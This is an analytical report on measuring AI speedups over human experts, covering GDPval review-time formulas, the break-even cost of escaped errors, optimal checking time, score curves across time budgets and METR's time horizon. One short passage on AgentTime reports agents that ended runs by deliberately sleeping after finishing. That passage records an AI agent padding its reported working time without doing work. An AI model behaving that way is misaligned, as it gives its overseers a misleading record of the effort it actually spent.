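In September 2025, OpenAI announced that leading AI models could complete the tasks in its GDPval benchmark about a hundred times faster and cheaper than human experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported the claim and OpenAI's caveat. Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark* quotes OpenAI's statement that the figures reflect "pure model inference time and API billing rates". They leave out the time an expert needs to check the output and redo it when it isn't good enough. With that time included, OpenAI's researchers estimated that GPT-5 made experts only 1.12 times as fast.

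### From 90 times as fast to 1.12 times

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) made this estimate for 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks called for products such as spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering designs. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks and the human work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the human and AI work without being told which was which. An expert took 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing a model's output took 109 minutes.

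In the simplest workflow, the model tries once. An expert reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand:

*expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert time*

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the graders preferred the model's work. For GPT-5, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, a saving of 44 minutes.

The expert can also ask for another attempt each time the output fails. With win rate *w* and up to *n* tries,

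*expected time = (model time + review time) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) ÷ w + (1 − w)ⁿ × expert time*

With no limit on tries, this becomes *(model time + review time) ÷ w*. It is the formula *t ÷ p* for the time to a correct answer, with review time included in *t*. The table gives the published results for four models, all since superseded, and adds the win rate divided by model time.

| Model | Win rate | Speedup by model time alone | Speedup with one try | Speedup with repeated tries | Wins per minute of model time |
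|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x | 0.10 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x | 0.13 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x | 0.09 |

GPT-5 helps the expert most but has the fewest wins per minute, fewer even than GPT-4o, which would slow the expert down. GPT-4o takes 1.2 minutes a task and GPT-5 takes 4.5, so at the same win rate GPT-4o would have more than three times as many wins per minute. But the faster model saves the expert only 3.3 minutes a task, and the expert spends 404 minutes on each task that has to be done by hand.

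Adding review time to the denominator corrects the ranking. GPT-4o then produces 0.07 wins per hour, o4-mini 0.16, o3 0.19 and GPT-5 0.21, while an expert working alone finishes 0.15 tasks per hour. Dividing each model's rate by the expert's gives that model's speedup with repeated tries.

Trying the model saves time only if its win rate is higher than the combined model and review time divided by the expert's time. For GPT-5, that threshold is 28%. GPT-4o's win rate is far below its threshold, so every further try makes the expert slower, while o4-mini's is only just above its threshold.

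Each extra percentage point of win rate saves the expert 4 minutes a task, while making GPT-5 instantaneous would save only 4.5 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues found that telling GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly raised its win rate by 5 points, which would save 20 minutes a task. If the extra checking took the model 15 minutes, the expert would still save 5 minutes, even though wins per minute of model time would fall from 0.09 to about 0.02.

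The cost advantage shrinks in the same way. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents a task and the expert's time cost $361, a ratio of 474 to 1. Reviewing the output cost another $86, and the ratio with one try was only 1.18 to 1.

### The ceiling set by review

If a model were instantaneous and always right, an expert who still reviewed every output would spend 109 minutes per task instead of 404. The speedup therefore can't exceed 404 ÷ 109, or about 3.7 times, unless the review gets shorter. Including the time GPT-5 takes to run lowers the maximum to 3.56.

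*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses this ceiling to bound GPT-5's speedup. The published speedup of 1.12 applies if the expert throws away every losing output and starts again. The speedup would be 3.56 if no losing output needed repair, and about 1.7 if repairs took half as long as doing the task by hand.

Evidence on how bad the losing outputs were suggests that the 1.12 speedup is too low. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate GPT-5's losing work. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only the bad or catastrophic outputs, they would redo about 18% of tasks and work about 2.2 times as fast, but would also hand over some work worse than their own. Around 3% of the losses were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. For these, the formula counts only the time to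 redo the task, which assumes that the reviewer catches them.

The 109-minute review time may be too high for an ordinary workplace. It comes from the first time each grader saw a task, and the graders were comparing at least two versions. A manager who already knew the task and had one version to read would probably be quicker. If the review took half as long, GPT-5's speedup with one try would be 1.32 and the ceiling would be 7.4.

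The calculation also includes the time spent reviewing the model's work but not the expert's, which supervisors often check too. If both needed 109 minutes of review each time, the speedup would rise from 1.12 to 1.20. Patwardhan and colleagues point out this omission and add that the expert's work might also be unusable.

Other assumptions make the estimate too high. The published figure multiplies the average loss rate by the average expert time, but the models won less often on longer tasks. Suppose a model wins 60% of the time on a one-hour task and 18% on a twelve-hour task. Its average win rate is 39%, so multiplying the averages gives about 4 hours of redone work per task. The true figure is 5.1 hours, because the model usually fails the long task. With GPT-5 saving only 44 minutes a task, a much smaller error of this kind would remove the gain.

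The formula also leaves out the time someone spends writing instructions. GDPval's prompts give the model all the context it needs, and when the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse. In an office, an expert may have to write down context they already know. If that took more than 44 minutes per task, the gain would disappear.

The speedup from repeated tries is particularly uncertain. The formula gives each try the same chance of success, which makes GPT-5 with two tries 1.21 times as fast as the expert. If GPT-5 always won the same 39% of tasks, a second try would waste 113.5 minutes on every task it had failed, and it would be only 0.94 times as fast. Patwardhan and colleagues expect a second try to go better than the first, because the expert can correct the prompt after a failure and will review faster. Which effect is larger depends on whether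 the failures come from poor instructions or from something the model can't do.

### Newer models

Win rates have risen a lot since then, while the speed advantage in model time has sometimes fallen. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied 70.9% of GDPval comparisons and worked at more than 11 times the experts' speed. If the experts' time is the same 404 minutes, the model took up to 37 minutes a task, about eight times as long as GPT-5.

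Putting those figures into the formula gives 37 + 109 + 0.291 × 404 = 263 minutes, which is 1.53 times as fast as the expert working alone. The speedup counting only model time fell from 90 to 11, but the speedup including review and redoing rose from 1.12 to 1.53. Wins and ties per minute of model time would be only about 0.02. An expert who did other work while the model ran would spend 227 minutes on the task, a speedup of 1.78.

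The speedup depends on whether ties count as good enough. Counting only clear wins, GPT-5.2 won 49.8% of comparisons, which gives a speedup of 1.16. Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as the share of outputs rated better than the expert's, but their 39.0% for GPT-5 is closer to OpenAI's later figure with ties (38.8%) than to its figure for clear wins (35.5%). The speedup of 1.53, which counts ties, is therefore probably the fairer comparison with GPT-5's 1.12. Counting ties is also reasonable because an employer has little reason to redo work as good as the expert's.

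OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At GPT-5.5's rate, trying the model once would make the expert at most 2.4 times as fast, even if the model took no time. Review would then take up 64% of the expert's working time, compared with 31% for GPT-5.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect checking to become a larger part of people's work for this reason. They also warn against reading high GDPval scores as evidence that AI can do whole jobs. The tasks are self-contained, the model receives only the files it needs, and nobody asks it to revise anything.

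The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* contain no GDPval score. The announcement does compare the models' speed on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These times come from simulations of how long the models take and don't include the time a person would spend checking the results.

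Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol on its adaptation of GDPval, which on the usual Elo scale means a judge would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. Astra used 24 turns per task and Sol used 45, so Astra may well have been faster. These scores can't go into the formula because, as Brand and Burnham note, the adaptation compares models with each other and not with experts.

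A company can replace the formula's assumptions with its own records. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) recommends tracking the full cost per successful task, including employee time and review. It also recommends recording how often the output was ready to use, needed correction, or needed a person to finish the job. If the company also knew the average time for each outcome, it would no longer have to assume that every failure means starting again.

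### Recorded times with and without AI

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, October 2026), a study of AI's energy use, gives recorded times for experts doing the 220 GDPval tasks with and without AI, based on records from the data company Snorkel AI. The unaided times cover reading the request and files, doing the work and checking it. The assisted times cover prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The experts with AI used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 in an ordinary chat window.

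The experts with AI took about 23% less time, which makes them 1.3 times as fast. The 95% interval runs from 5.3% more time to 45.9% less, so the data are compatible with a small slowdown or with a speedup of 1.85. The GDPval formula gives a speedup of up to 2.1 with Opus 4.7's score of 80.3%, but it assumes that experts accept or reject a finished product, whereas these experts could work with the AI throughout the task.

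The 23% also covers only those of the 220 tasks on which another AI model, GLM 5.2, working alone, matched or beat the assisted expert, and it gives more weight to occupations in larger parts of the economy. The choice of tasks affects the result a lot. Zeinali and colleagues publish enough totals to calculate the value of the experts' time at median wages. With AI, that value was 26% lower on the tasks where GLM 5.2 matched the assisted expert and 48% lower on the tasks where it matched the unaided expert.

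Different people did the assisted and unaided versions, so some of the difference on any task comes from who did it. The assisted work also seems to have been better. According to an AI judge that agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, GLM 5.2 matched the assisted work only about half as often as the unaided work. If the assisted work was better, the time saving alone understates the benefit of AI.

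On the tasks where GLM 5.2 matched the assisted experts, it took about 84% less time, making it about six times as fast. This figure leaves out the time someone would need to check its work, and without checking, nobody would know on which tasks it had matched the experts.

The recorded times also raise doubts about the 404 minutes. The median unaided time in the new records is 2.34 hours, but Patwardhan and colleagues report a median of 5 hours for the same tasks. Their figures come from the experts' own reports, which other experts reviewed. Their paper also gives an average of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) for these 220 tasks, well above the 404 minutes in its speed calculation. The table shows how GPT-5's results change with the expert's time if the review still takes 109 minutes.

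| Average expert time | Win rate needed to save time | Speedup with one try | Ceiling set by review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202 minutes (half the published figure) | 56% | 0.85x | 1.9x |
| 404 minutes | 28% | 1.12x | 3.7x |
| 569 minutes | 20% | 1.24x | 5.2x |

If experts really needed only half the time, GPT-5 would have slowed them down. An error in the human times can therefore change the conclusion about whether AI helps, while even a large error in GPT-5's 4.5 minutes would barely affect it.

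### The break-even error cost

GDPval's formula assumes that the reviewer catches every output that isn't good enough. Reviewers miss some, and a reviewer who barely looks will miss more and finish sooner. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who use AI to write a one-page brief with figures from company filings. Writing the brief by hand takes 90 minutes. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. The second analyst is almost six times as fast, but has handed over two escaped errors.

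Whether this was a good trade depends on how much trouble the errors cause later. The second analyst saved 28 minutes and let through two errors, so the quick method pays only if each error costs less than 14 minutes to deal with. Lijo proposes reporting this limit for studies of AI assistance:

*break-even error cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task*

Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through 3 extra errors per 100 tasks. The break-even point is 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes per error, so using AI saves time overall only if the average escaped error causes less than ten hours of trouble. Health economists use the same kind of ratio to compare treatments, with money in place of minutes and health in place of errors.

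In the invented case from the start, the AI system saves 28 minutes a question but gives 30 more wrong answers per hundred. If nobody catches them, the AI system and the person break even when each extra wrong answer takes 28 ÷ 0.3, or about 93 minutes, to put right later. A client can use this figure to choose between them, unlike the tenfold lead in accuracy per minute. The AI system is the better choice if putting an error right takes an hour, but not if it takes a day.

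The ratio is useful only when AI improves speed or accuracy but worsens the other. If AI improves both, it saves time overall however long an error takes to repair, and if it worsens both, it never does. If AI makes people slower but more accurate, the rule reverses, and AI saves time overall when an error takes longer to repair than the break-even figure.

Measuring escaped errors requires someone to audit the finished work from both groups without knowing who used AI. It also takes many samples, because escaped errors are usually rare. Suppose auditors check 100 pieces from each group and find 5 with errors in the AI group and 2 in the other. The difference is 3 per 100, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 fewer errors with AI to 8 more. With 18 minutes saved per piece, 8 extra errors per 100 would lower the break-even time per escaped error from 600 minutes to 225. At the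 other end of the interval, AI would reduce errors, so it would save time no matter how much time each error took up. Studies that report a break-even figure should therefore also report the uncertainty in the error difference.

The figure also uses a single average cost per error. A wrong colour on a slide and a wrong dose in a prescription both count as one escaped error, so an organisation whose errors vary this much would need to count them separately.

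### How long to check

Lijo also works out how long a sensible worker would check an AI draft, using a theory of search from the 1940s. The model assumes a draft contains at most one important error. If the error is there, the worker finds it after 5 minutes on average, with the same chance of finding it in each further minute of checking. Repairing the error takes 10 minutes, while missing it loses 600 minutes.

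Finding the error therefore saves 590 minutes. The chance of finding it in the next minute is about a fifth of the chance that it is there and still unfound. Another minute of checking pays for itself until that second chance falls to 5 ÷ 590, or 0.85%. In general,

*threshold = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of an escaped error − cost of repairing it)*

*checking time = average time to find an error × ln(draft error rate ÷ threshold)*

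where *ln* is the natural logarithm. If the draft error rate is already below the threshold, checking isn't worth the time.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Finished work with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

Until an AI system is good enough to use unchecked, improving it makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the worker checks better drafts less and stops at the same remaining risk of error. Cutting the draft error rate from 30% to 3% saves 11.5 minutes of checking, but the finished work is just as likely to contain an error. Making errors easier to find does improve the finished work, because it lowers the risk at which the worker stops checking.

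The exact figures depend on how we assume workers search for errors. If a worker stops checking after finding one error, for example, the share of finished work with an error is no longer quite constant. It is 0.60% when 30% of drafts have an error and 0.84% when 2% do.

Suppose that 30% of drafts contain an error but the worker believes only 3% do. The worker checks for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8, finds fewer errors to repair, and finishes about 12 minutes sooner. But 8.5% of the finished work now contains an error, ten times as much as before. At 600 minutes each, the extra errors add an average of 46 minutes per task, so over-trusting the AI adds about 34 minutes overall. Anyone who timed the work without auditing it would record a 12-minute improvement.

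Overestimating the error rate loses less time than underestimating it. A worker who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is checks for too long and loses about 7 minutes a task. So when the error rate is uncertain, it is safer to check too much than too little.

Lijo tested the effect of over-trust on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs, each containing nine financial figures, that a smaller model had drafted from company filings. The filings were made after both models' training data were collected. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking a whole brief took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that got through as 10 hours. A full check would therefore take 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

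The main comparison used 40 drafts, and the experimenter had inserted one wrong figure into 30% of them. The reviewer let no errors through when it was told the true rate. When it was told that the rate was 3%, it made about 7 fewer lookups per draft and looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error.

Using the times set in the instructions, the false belief saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to 135 minutes lost to escaped errors. The time saved would have equaled the time lost if each escaped error had counted as about 95 minutes, rather than the 600 in the instructions. The model corrected the mistake whenever it looked at a line that exposed it, so all the escaped errors came from reviews in which it hadn't looked at one.

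Warning the reviewer to treat the 3% figure as unverified made little difference, and 17.5% of briefs still contained an error. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, the model labeled the figure unverified and then checked nothing. Leaving an unreliable track record out of the instructions seems safer than including it with a warning.

The reviewer's behavior differed from the model of checking in two ways. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and varied that rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, with little of the gradual adjustment the formula predicts. Nine lookups also covered every figure, so a full check left no errors, whereas under the formula some risk always remains.

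The paper is a preprint by one author, who prepared it with substantial help from Claude. Its experiment tested one reviewer model, and no people, on one kind of task, and the model's instructions stated the penalty for an error. People rarely know that penalty so exactly, and they may get bored or feel responsible for the result. The prediction that over-trust makes work faster and worse doesn't depend on the particular search formula, but the size of the effect among office workers hasn't been measured yet.

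People who think checking AI work is a waste of time are sometimes right. In 140 briefs without inserted errors, the smaller model made no mistakes. In a separate test on 20 of its drafts, the reviewer checked every line and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together took 3.2 times as long and cost 2.2 times as much as having the larger model write the brief alone.

If the 140 briefs count as independent, the true error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence, which is under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile. About 67 clean briefs would have been enough to show that. When an escaped error matters more, it takes more clean drafts to justify skipping the full check. To show that the error rate is below the 0.85% threshold in the earlier example, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

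## Comparing scores across time budgets

Working for longer usually improves the work, and checking for longer catches more errors. Some workers gain much more from extra time than others, so their rankings can change with the time budget.

A score curve shows how a worker's or system's score changes with the time or money spent. In an invented example, an AI system and a person do the same task at three time budgets.

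| Time budget | AI system's score | Person's score | AI system's points per hour | Person's points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 8 hours | 70 | 70 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 32 hours | 72 | 90 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The AI system wins at one hour, the two tie at eight, and the person wins at 32.

Points per hour is highest at one hour for both the AI and the person. If we used it to choose a budget, we would stop the person at 30 points, although they could reach 90 with more time. Stopping after an hour makes sense if there are 32 separate tasks, since 30 points on each adds up to 960, but not if there is only one. Points per hour is highest at the shortest budget whenever returns diminish from the start, because each extra hour adds less than the average hour before it.

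The measure is even less useful when the AI system and the person work for different lengths of time. If the AI system stops after one hour and the person after 32, the AI system earns 21 times as many points per hour, even though its work scores 30 points lower.

### Five measures from the same two curves

METR's July survey of metrics, by Tom Cunningham, defines several ways to summarise such curves. The table applies the main ones to the example, assuming that scores rise in a straight line between the measured budgets.

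| Measure | Result in the example | When it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | 60 to 30 at 1 hour, 72 to 90 at 32 hours | It always exists, but says little if scores are still rising |
| Time to a fixed score | For 60 points, 1 hour for the AI system and 6.25 for the person | One side never reaches the score |
| Human-equivalent time | The AI system's first hour is worth 6.25 human hours | The AI system scores higher than any person did |
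| Budget where the curves cross | 8 hours | The AI system is ahead at every budget |
| Score net of the cost of time | 62 each, if an hour costs 1 point | Nobody can say what an hour is worth in points |

Whether the AI system or the person is faster depends on the score chosen. The AI system reaches 60 points about six times as fast as the person, and both reach 70 in eight hours. The AI system takes 32 hours to reach 72, about three times as long as the person, who takes 10.4. The AI system never reaches 90, so there is no ratio for that score. A single ratio describes the whole comparison only if the times to reach every score differ by the same factor.

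Human-equivalent time is how long a person would need to match the AI system's score. It is 6.25 hours for the AI system's first hour of work and 10.4 hours for its full 32 hours. Running the AI system 32 times as long therefore adds only about four hours of human-equivalent time.

A small change in scores can shift the crossing point a lot. If the AI system scored 5 points more at every budget, the curves would cross at 14.7 hours instead of 8. The crossing point would be zero if the person were ahead at every budget, and there would be none if the AI system were always ahead. METR notes that in the latter case, the ratio of the times they take to reach a fixed score would still be useful.

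For the last measure, points are deducted for each hour worked, and each side stops when its net score is highest. With a deduction of 1 point an hour, both do best by stopping after eight hours, and each scores 70 − 8 = 62 points. They tie at any deduction between 0.83 and 1.43 points an hour. Below that range, the person scores higher by working for 32 hours, and above it, the AI system scores higher by stopping after one hour.

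An hour of a person's time rarely costs the same as an hour of an AI system's, so measuring budgets in dollars instead of hours also moves the point where the curves cross. Suppose the person costs $100 an hour and the AI system $10. The AI system then reaches 72 points for $320, and the person needs $1,040 to match it. If the AI system never scores above 72, the curves cross at $1,040, which buys 10.4 hours of the person's time or 104 hours of the AI system's.

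Some of these results depend on how scores change between the measured budgets. If scores rose by equal amounts with each doubling of time, the person would reach 60 points in 4.8 hours instead of 6.25. Measuring scores at a fourth budget would help more than using a more sophisticated formula to estimate them.

### Crossings between people and AI

Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on *RE-Bench*, a set of seven machine learning research tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agents at 32. The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so the result doesn't show what one expert would achieve in 32 hours of continuous work. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

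METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware, to look for the dollar budget at which the AI and human curves cross. METR started AI agents from a record set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds, and spent up to $10,000 on each run. It estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

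On that assumption, Claude Opus 4.8 did at least as well as people with the same money up to a budget of $3,300. For GPT-5.5 the figure was $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no real improvement, so their crossing point was zero. But the results depend heavily on the human estimate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Crossing for Opus 4.8 | Crossing for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
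| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Raising the estimated human cost tenfold raises Opus 4.8's crossing point by a factor of 120, and the order of the two models reverses at the lowest human cost. The $14,400 is also more than METR spent on any run. The human estimate is based largely on interviews with two contributors, who recalled how long six of their improvements had taken. It leaves out most of their background thinking, which one of them estimated at about 500 hours over a year. Including that time would raise the human cost and the crossing points.

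The AI curves also have problems. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its agents ran them inefficiently. The contest's maintainer would accept only some of what the agents found, which accounts for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, but the crossing points in the table use the full speedups.

Running an agent twice does not double the gain, even if the agent beats people with the first $1,000. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run mostly looks for the ones the first already found, while people go on to find others. In July, METR thought that AI curves flattened sooner than human ones on most tasks, but expected this to change.

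### Crossings between AI systems

The score curves of different AI systems can also cross. In *ScienceIDE*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models up to an hour for each of 85 tasks, in which the models repaired or completed scientific simulation code. After ten minutes, GPT-6 Astra had solved 49.6% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 had solved 25.9%. Fable overtook Astra at about 31 minutes and finished with 67.1% to Astra's 63.1%.

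The early lead is more certain than the late one. The gap was about 20 tasks at ten minutes but only three or four at the end, and Fable tried each task only once.

When scores are divided by time, the ranking can depend on which time is used. Dividing by the one-hour limit puts Fable ahead, with 1.12 percentage points per minute to Astra's 1.05. But Astra worked for an average of 9.4 minutes per task and Fable for 16.8, and dividing by those times puts Astra ahead, with 6.7 points per minute to Fable's 4.0. Anyone publishing a rate should therefore state whether it uses the time allowed or the time taken.

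In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of a crossing because they ran the models separately at each time limit. Their 26 engineering tasks, which include designing an aircraft and speeding up a database, have full time limits of 4 to 18 hours. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result.

| Share of the full time limit | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
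|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 2.9 | 8.1 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| 1/32 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| 1/8 | 22.1 | 27.6 | 14.4 | 26.6 |
| 1/4 | 34.1 | 32.3 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 1/2 | 43.5 | 38.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |
| Full | 54.6 | 44.2 | 41.6 | 41.2 |

Astra leads Fable up to an eighth of the time limit, they are about level at a quarter, and Fable leads by ten points at the full limit. Opus trails Sol at every shorter limit and matches it at the full limit. None of the four curves has flattened by then, so a longer limit might change the order again.

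Score per hour allowed falls for all four models as the time budget grows, but by very different amounts. From the shortest budget to the longest, it falls by a factor of about 23 for Astra and about 7 for Fable. The choice of budget therefore matters more than any difference between the models at a single budget.

### How much extra time buys

A longer time limit can raise an AI agent's score but lower its score per hour. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents write new tasks for training another AI model. A task counts only if that model solves it in one to four of six attempts, because tasks it always or never solves are of little use for training. Kimi K3 averaged 0.184 out of 1 with a 45-minute limit and 0.541 with a 180-minute limit, which is about three times the score for four times the time.

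Kimi K3 worked for 45.7 minutes a session under the shorter limit and 139 minutes under the longer one. The share of sessions with a usable result rose from about 19% to 60%, so its score per hour barely changed, from 0.24 to 0.23, and the time per usable task stayed close to four hours. Sessions that end too soon mostly produce nothing usable, because the agent can only find out how hard a new task is for the other model by letting it try, and then needs time to adjust the task and test it again.

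Either limit would therefore suit someone who only wants a large supply of training tasks, but someone who needs a usable task from a particular session would do better with the longer one. Luo and colleagues tested only one agent at both limits, so their result doesn't show a crossing. It still suggests caution about their ranking of five agents at 45 minutes, where all five scored below 0.2.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated how much longer a model takes if it makes half as many errors. It looked at models that no other model beat on both speed and accuracy. The last column below, calculated from those estimates, gives the error rate that the faster model must exceed for the slower one to have the higher accuracy per minute.

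| Benchmark | Increase in time when errors halve | Error rate above which accuracy per minute rises |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 6.0 times | 91% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, contest mathematics | 2.8 times | 78% |
| MATH Level 5, harder school mathematics | 1.7 times | 58% |

GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing gets 75% wrong. From that starting point or better, halving the error rate always lowers accuracy per minute if doing so takes as much extra time as Epoch estimates. For example, going from 80% to 90% correct would cut accuracy per minute by about 81%.

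The estimates date from 2025 and cover models that are now old. They also compare different models, many of them small and built for speed, rather than the same model given more time. When Epoch left out OpenAI and Google, which made most of the models on the frontier, the three increases rose to 8.9, 3.0 and 2.5 times.

### What a stated time limit changes

A tester can draw a score curve by recording intermediate results during one long run, or by doing a separate run for each budget. METR's survey points out that the two methods are comparable only if the worker's choices don't depend on what it expects to happen later. People, for example, plan a job differently when they have a week than when they have a day.

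METR wrote that nobody knew how large this effect was in practice. Cole and colleagues have since measured it for Claude Opus 5.5 by changing only the time limit. Opus scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design with an eight-hour limit than with a four-hour limit, although 38 of the 48 runs with the longer limit finished within four hours. It scored 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges, where 40 of the 48 runs with the longer limit finished within four hours. No run in either comparison reached its limit.

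The aircraft task shows that a time limit can affect a score even when it doesn't cut a run short. Opus used all twelve of its test flights in every run. With a four-hour limit, it made the last flight after a median of 51 minutes, and with eight hours, after 79 minutes. With sixteen hours, it spaced the flights much further apart and scored another 10.8 points. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours whether it had eight hours or sixteen, and its score didn't change.

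Four hours into an eight-hour run, Opus may therefore be well ahead of anything it would do with a four-hour limit. But on two other tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging the functions of a program, full-length runs scored about the same at the halfway point as finished half-length runs. Scores taken partway through a long run can stand in for scores from shorter runs, but the tester needs a few runs with shorter time limits to check them.

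The ScienceIDE curves come from one-hour runs, so they don't show how Fable would have performed if it had been told it had only ten minutes. It might have worked faster. The separate runs in OWE-Bench show a similar pattern for a newer version of Fable, so it is less likely that the crossing came from using one-hour runs to estimate ten-minute scores.

Scores also depend on whether the budget goes to one run or several, so a total such as "eight hours" doesn't fully describe it. On five tasks, Cole and colleagues gave Opus and Sol either one run at the full time limit or two runs at half the limit, keeping whichever of the two did better on the practice cases. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher on average. In RE-Bench, by contrast, some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts.

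In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told AI agents to keep working for a full period rather than setting a time limit. They gave three agents 222 tasks and requested three different durations for each task, with the longest typically 16 times the shortest. When the requested duration increased 16-fold, Astra worked 12.1 times as long, GPT-5.6 Sol worked 5.0 times as long, and Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times as long.

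Extra time usually didn't raise the score. For each agent, nearly two thirds of tasks got the same score at the longest requested time as at the shortest, and about a quarter got a higher one. When the score stays the same, Astra's score per minute falls about twelvefold and Fable's only by about half, because Astra follows the requested time more closely. Some of the recorded time wasn't spent working. Of the 158 Astra runs the researchers could classify, 14 ended with the agent deliberately sleeping after it seemed to have finished, and 74 ended with it rechecking earlier work.

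Fable's working time changed little in response to these requests, whereas in OWE-Bench the newer Fable used between 82% and 88% of every limit. The type of task probably explains much of the difference. All the OWE-Bench tasks are open-ended, so there is always something left to improve, and in AgentTime Fable's working time followed the request much more closely on tasks of that kind.

In a fair comparison, evaluators tell the person and the AI system the same time budget and scoring rule before they start. The evaluators also report how long each one worked, because if an agent stops after one hour of an eight-hour budget, its score does not show what it can do in eight hours.

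### The time horizon measures something else

METR's time horizon is also a number of minutes or hours, but of human work: the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. To find it, METR runs the system on tasks of many lengths and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^b)*

The number *b* describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When the task length equals the horizon, the chance is 50% for any *b*. With *b* = 1 and a horizon of eight hours, the chance is 80% on a two-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour one.

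In the invented case from the start of the report, the AI system succeeds on 60% of questions that take a person 30 minutes. If *b* is 1, its time horizon is 30 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 45 minutes. The horizon would be the same whether the system took two seconds or two hours on each question, as long as it gave the same answers.

A 50% chance of success is also too low for most uses. With the same curve, this system would reach 80% on tasks of about 11 minutes and 99% only on tasks under half a minute.

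Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in early 2025. They estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By late 2026, strong models fail too few of the available tasks for the method to work well. AISI, quoted in METR's survey, says that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are so high that "time horizons become impossible to calculate". On 26 September, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that METR had last updated its page of time horizons on 8 May, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1.

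The horizon can be measured only if the curve falls to 50% within the range of task lengths tested. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model still succeeds on 80% of them. The horizon is then 64 hours if *b* is 1 and 256 hours if *b* is 0.5, and the test contains no tasks long enough to show which is closer.

METR itself gives two other limitations. Scoring each task as a pass or a fail discards information. In the example with the two curves, suppose the pass mark is the 70 points that a person reaches in eight hours. An AI system with 69 points fails and one with 71 passes, although their human-equivalent times are 7.8 and 9.2 hours. With the full scores, it would take fewer runs to distinguish models, but researchers would need to know much more of the human curve than where it crosses the pass mark.

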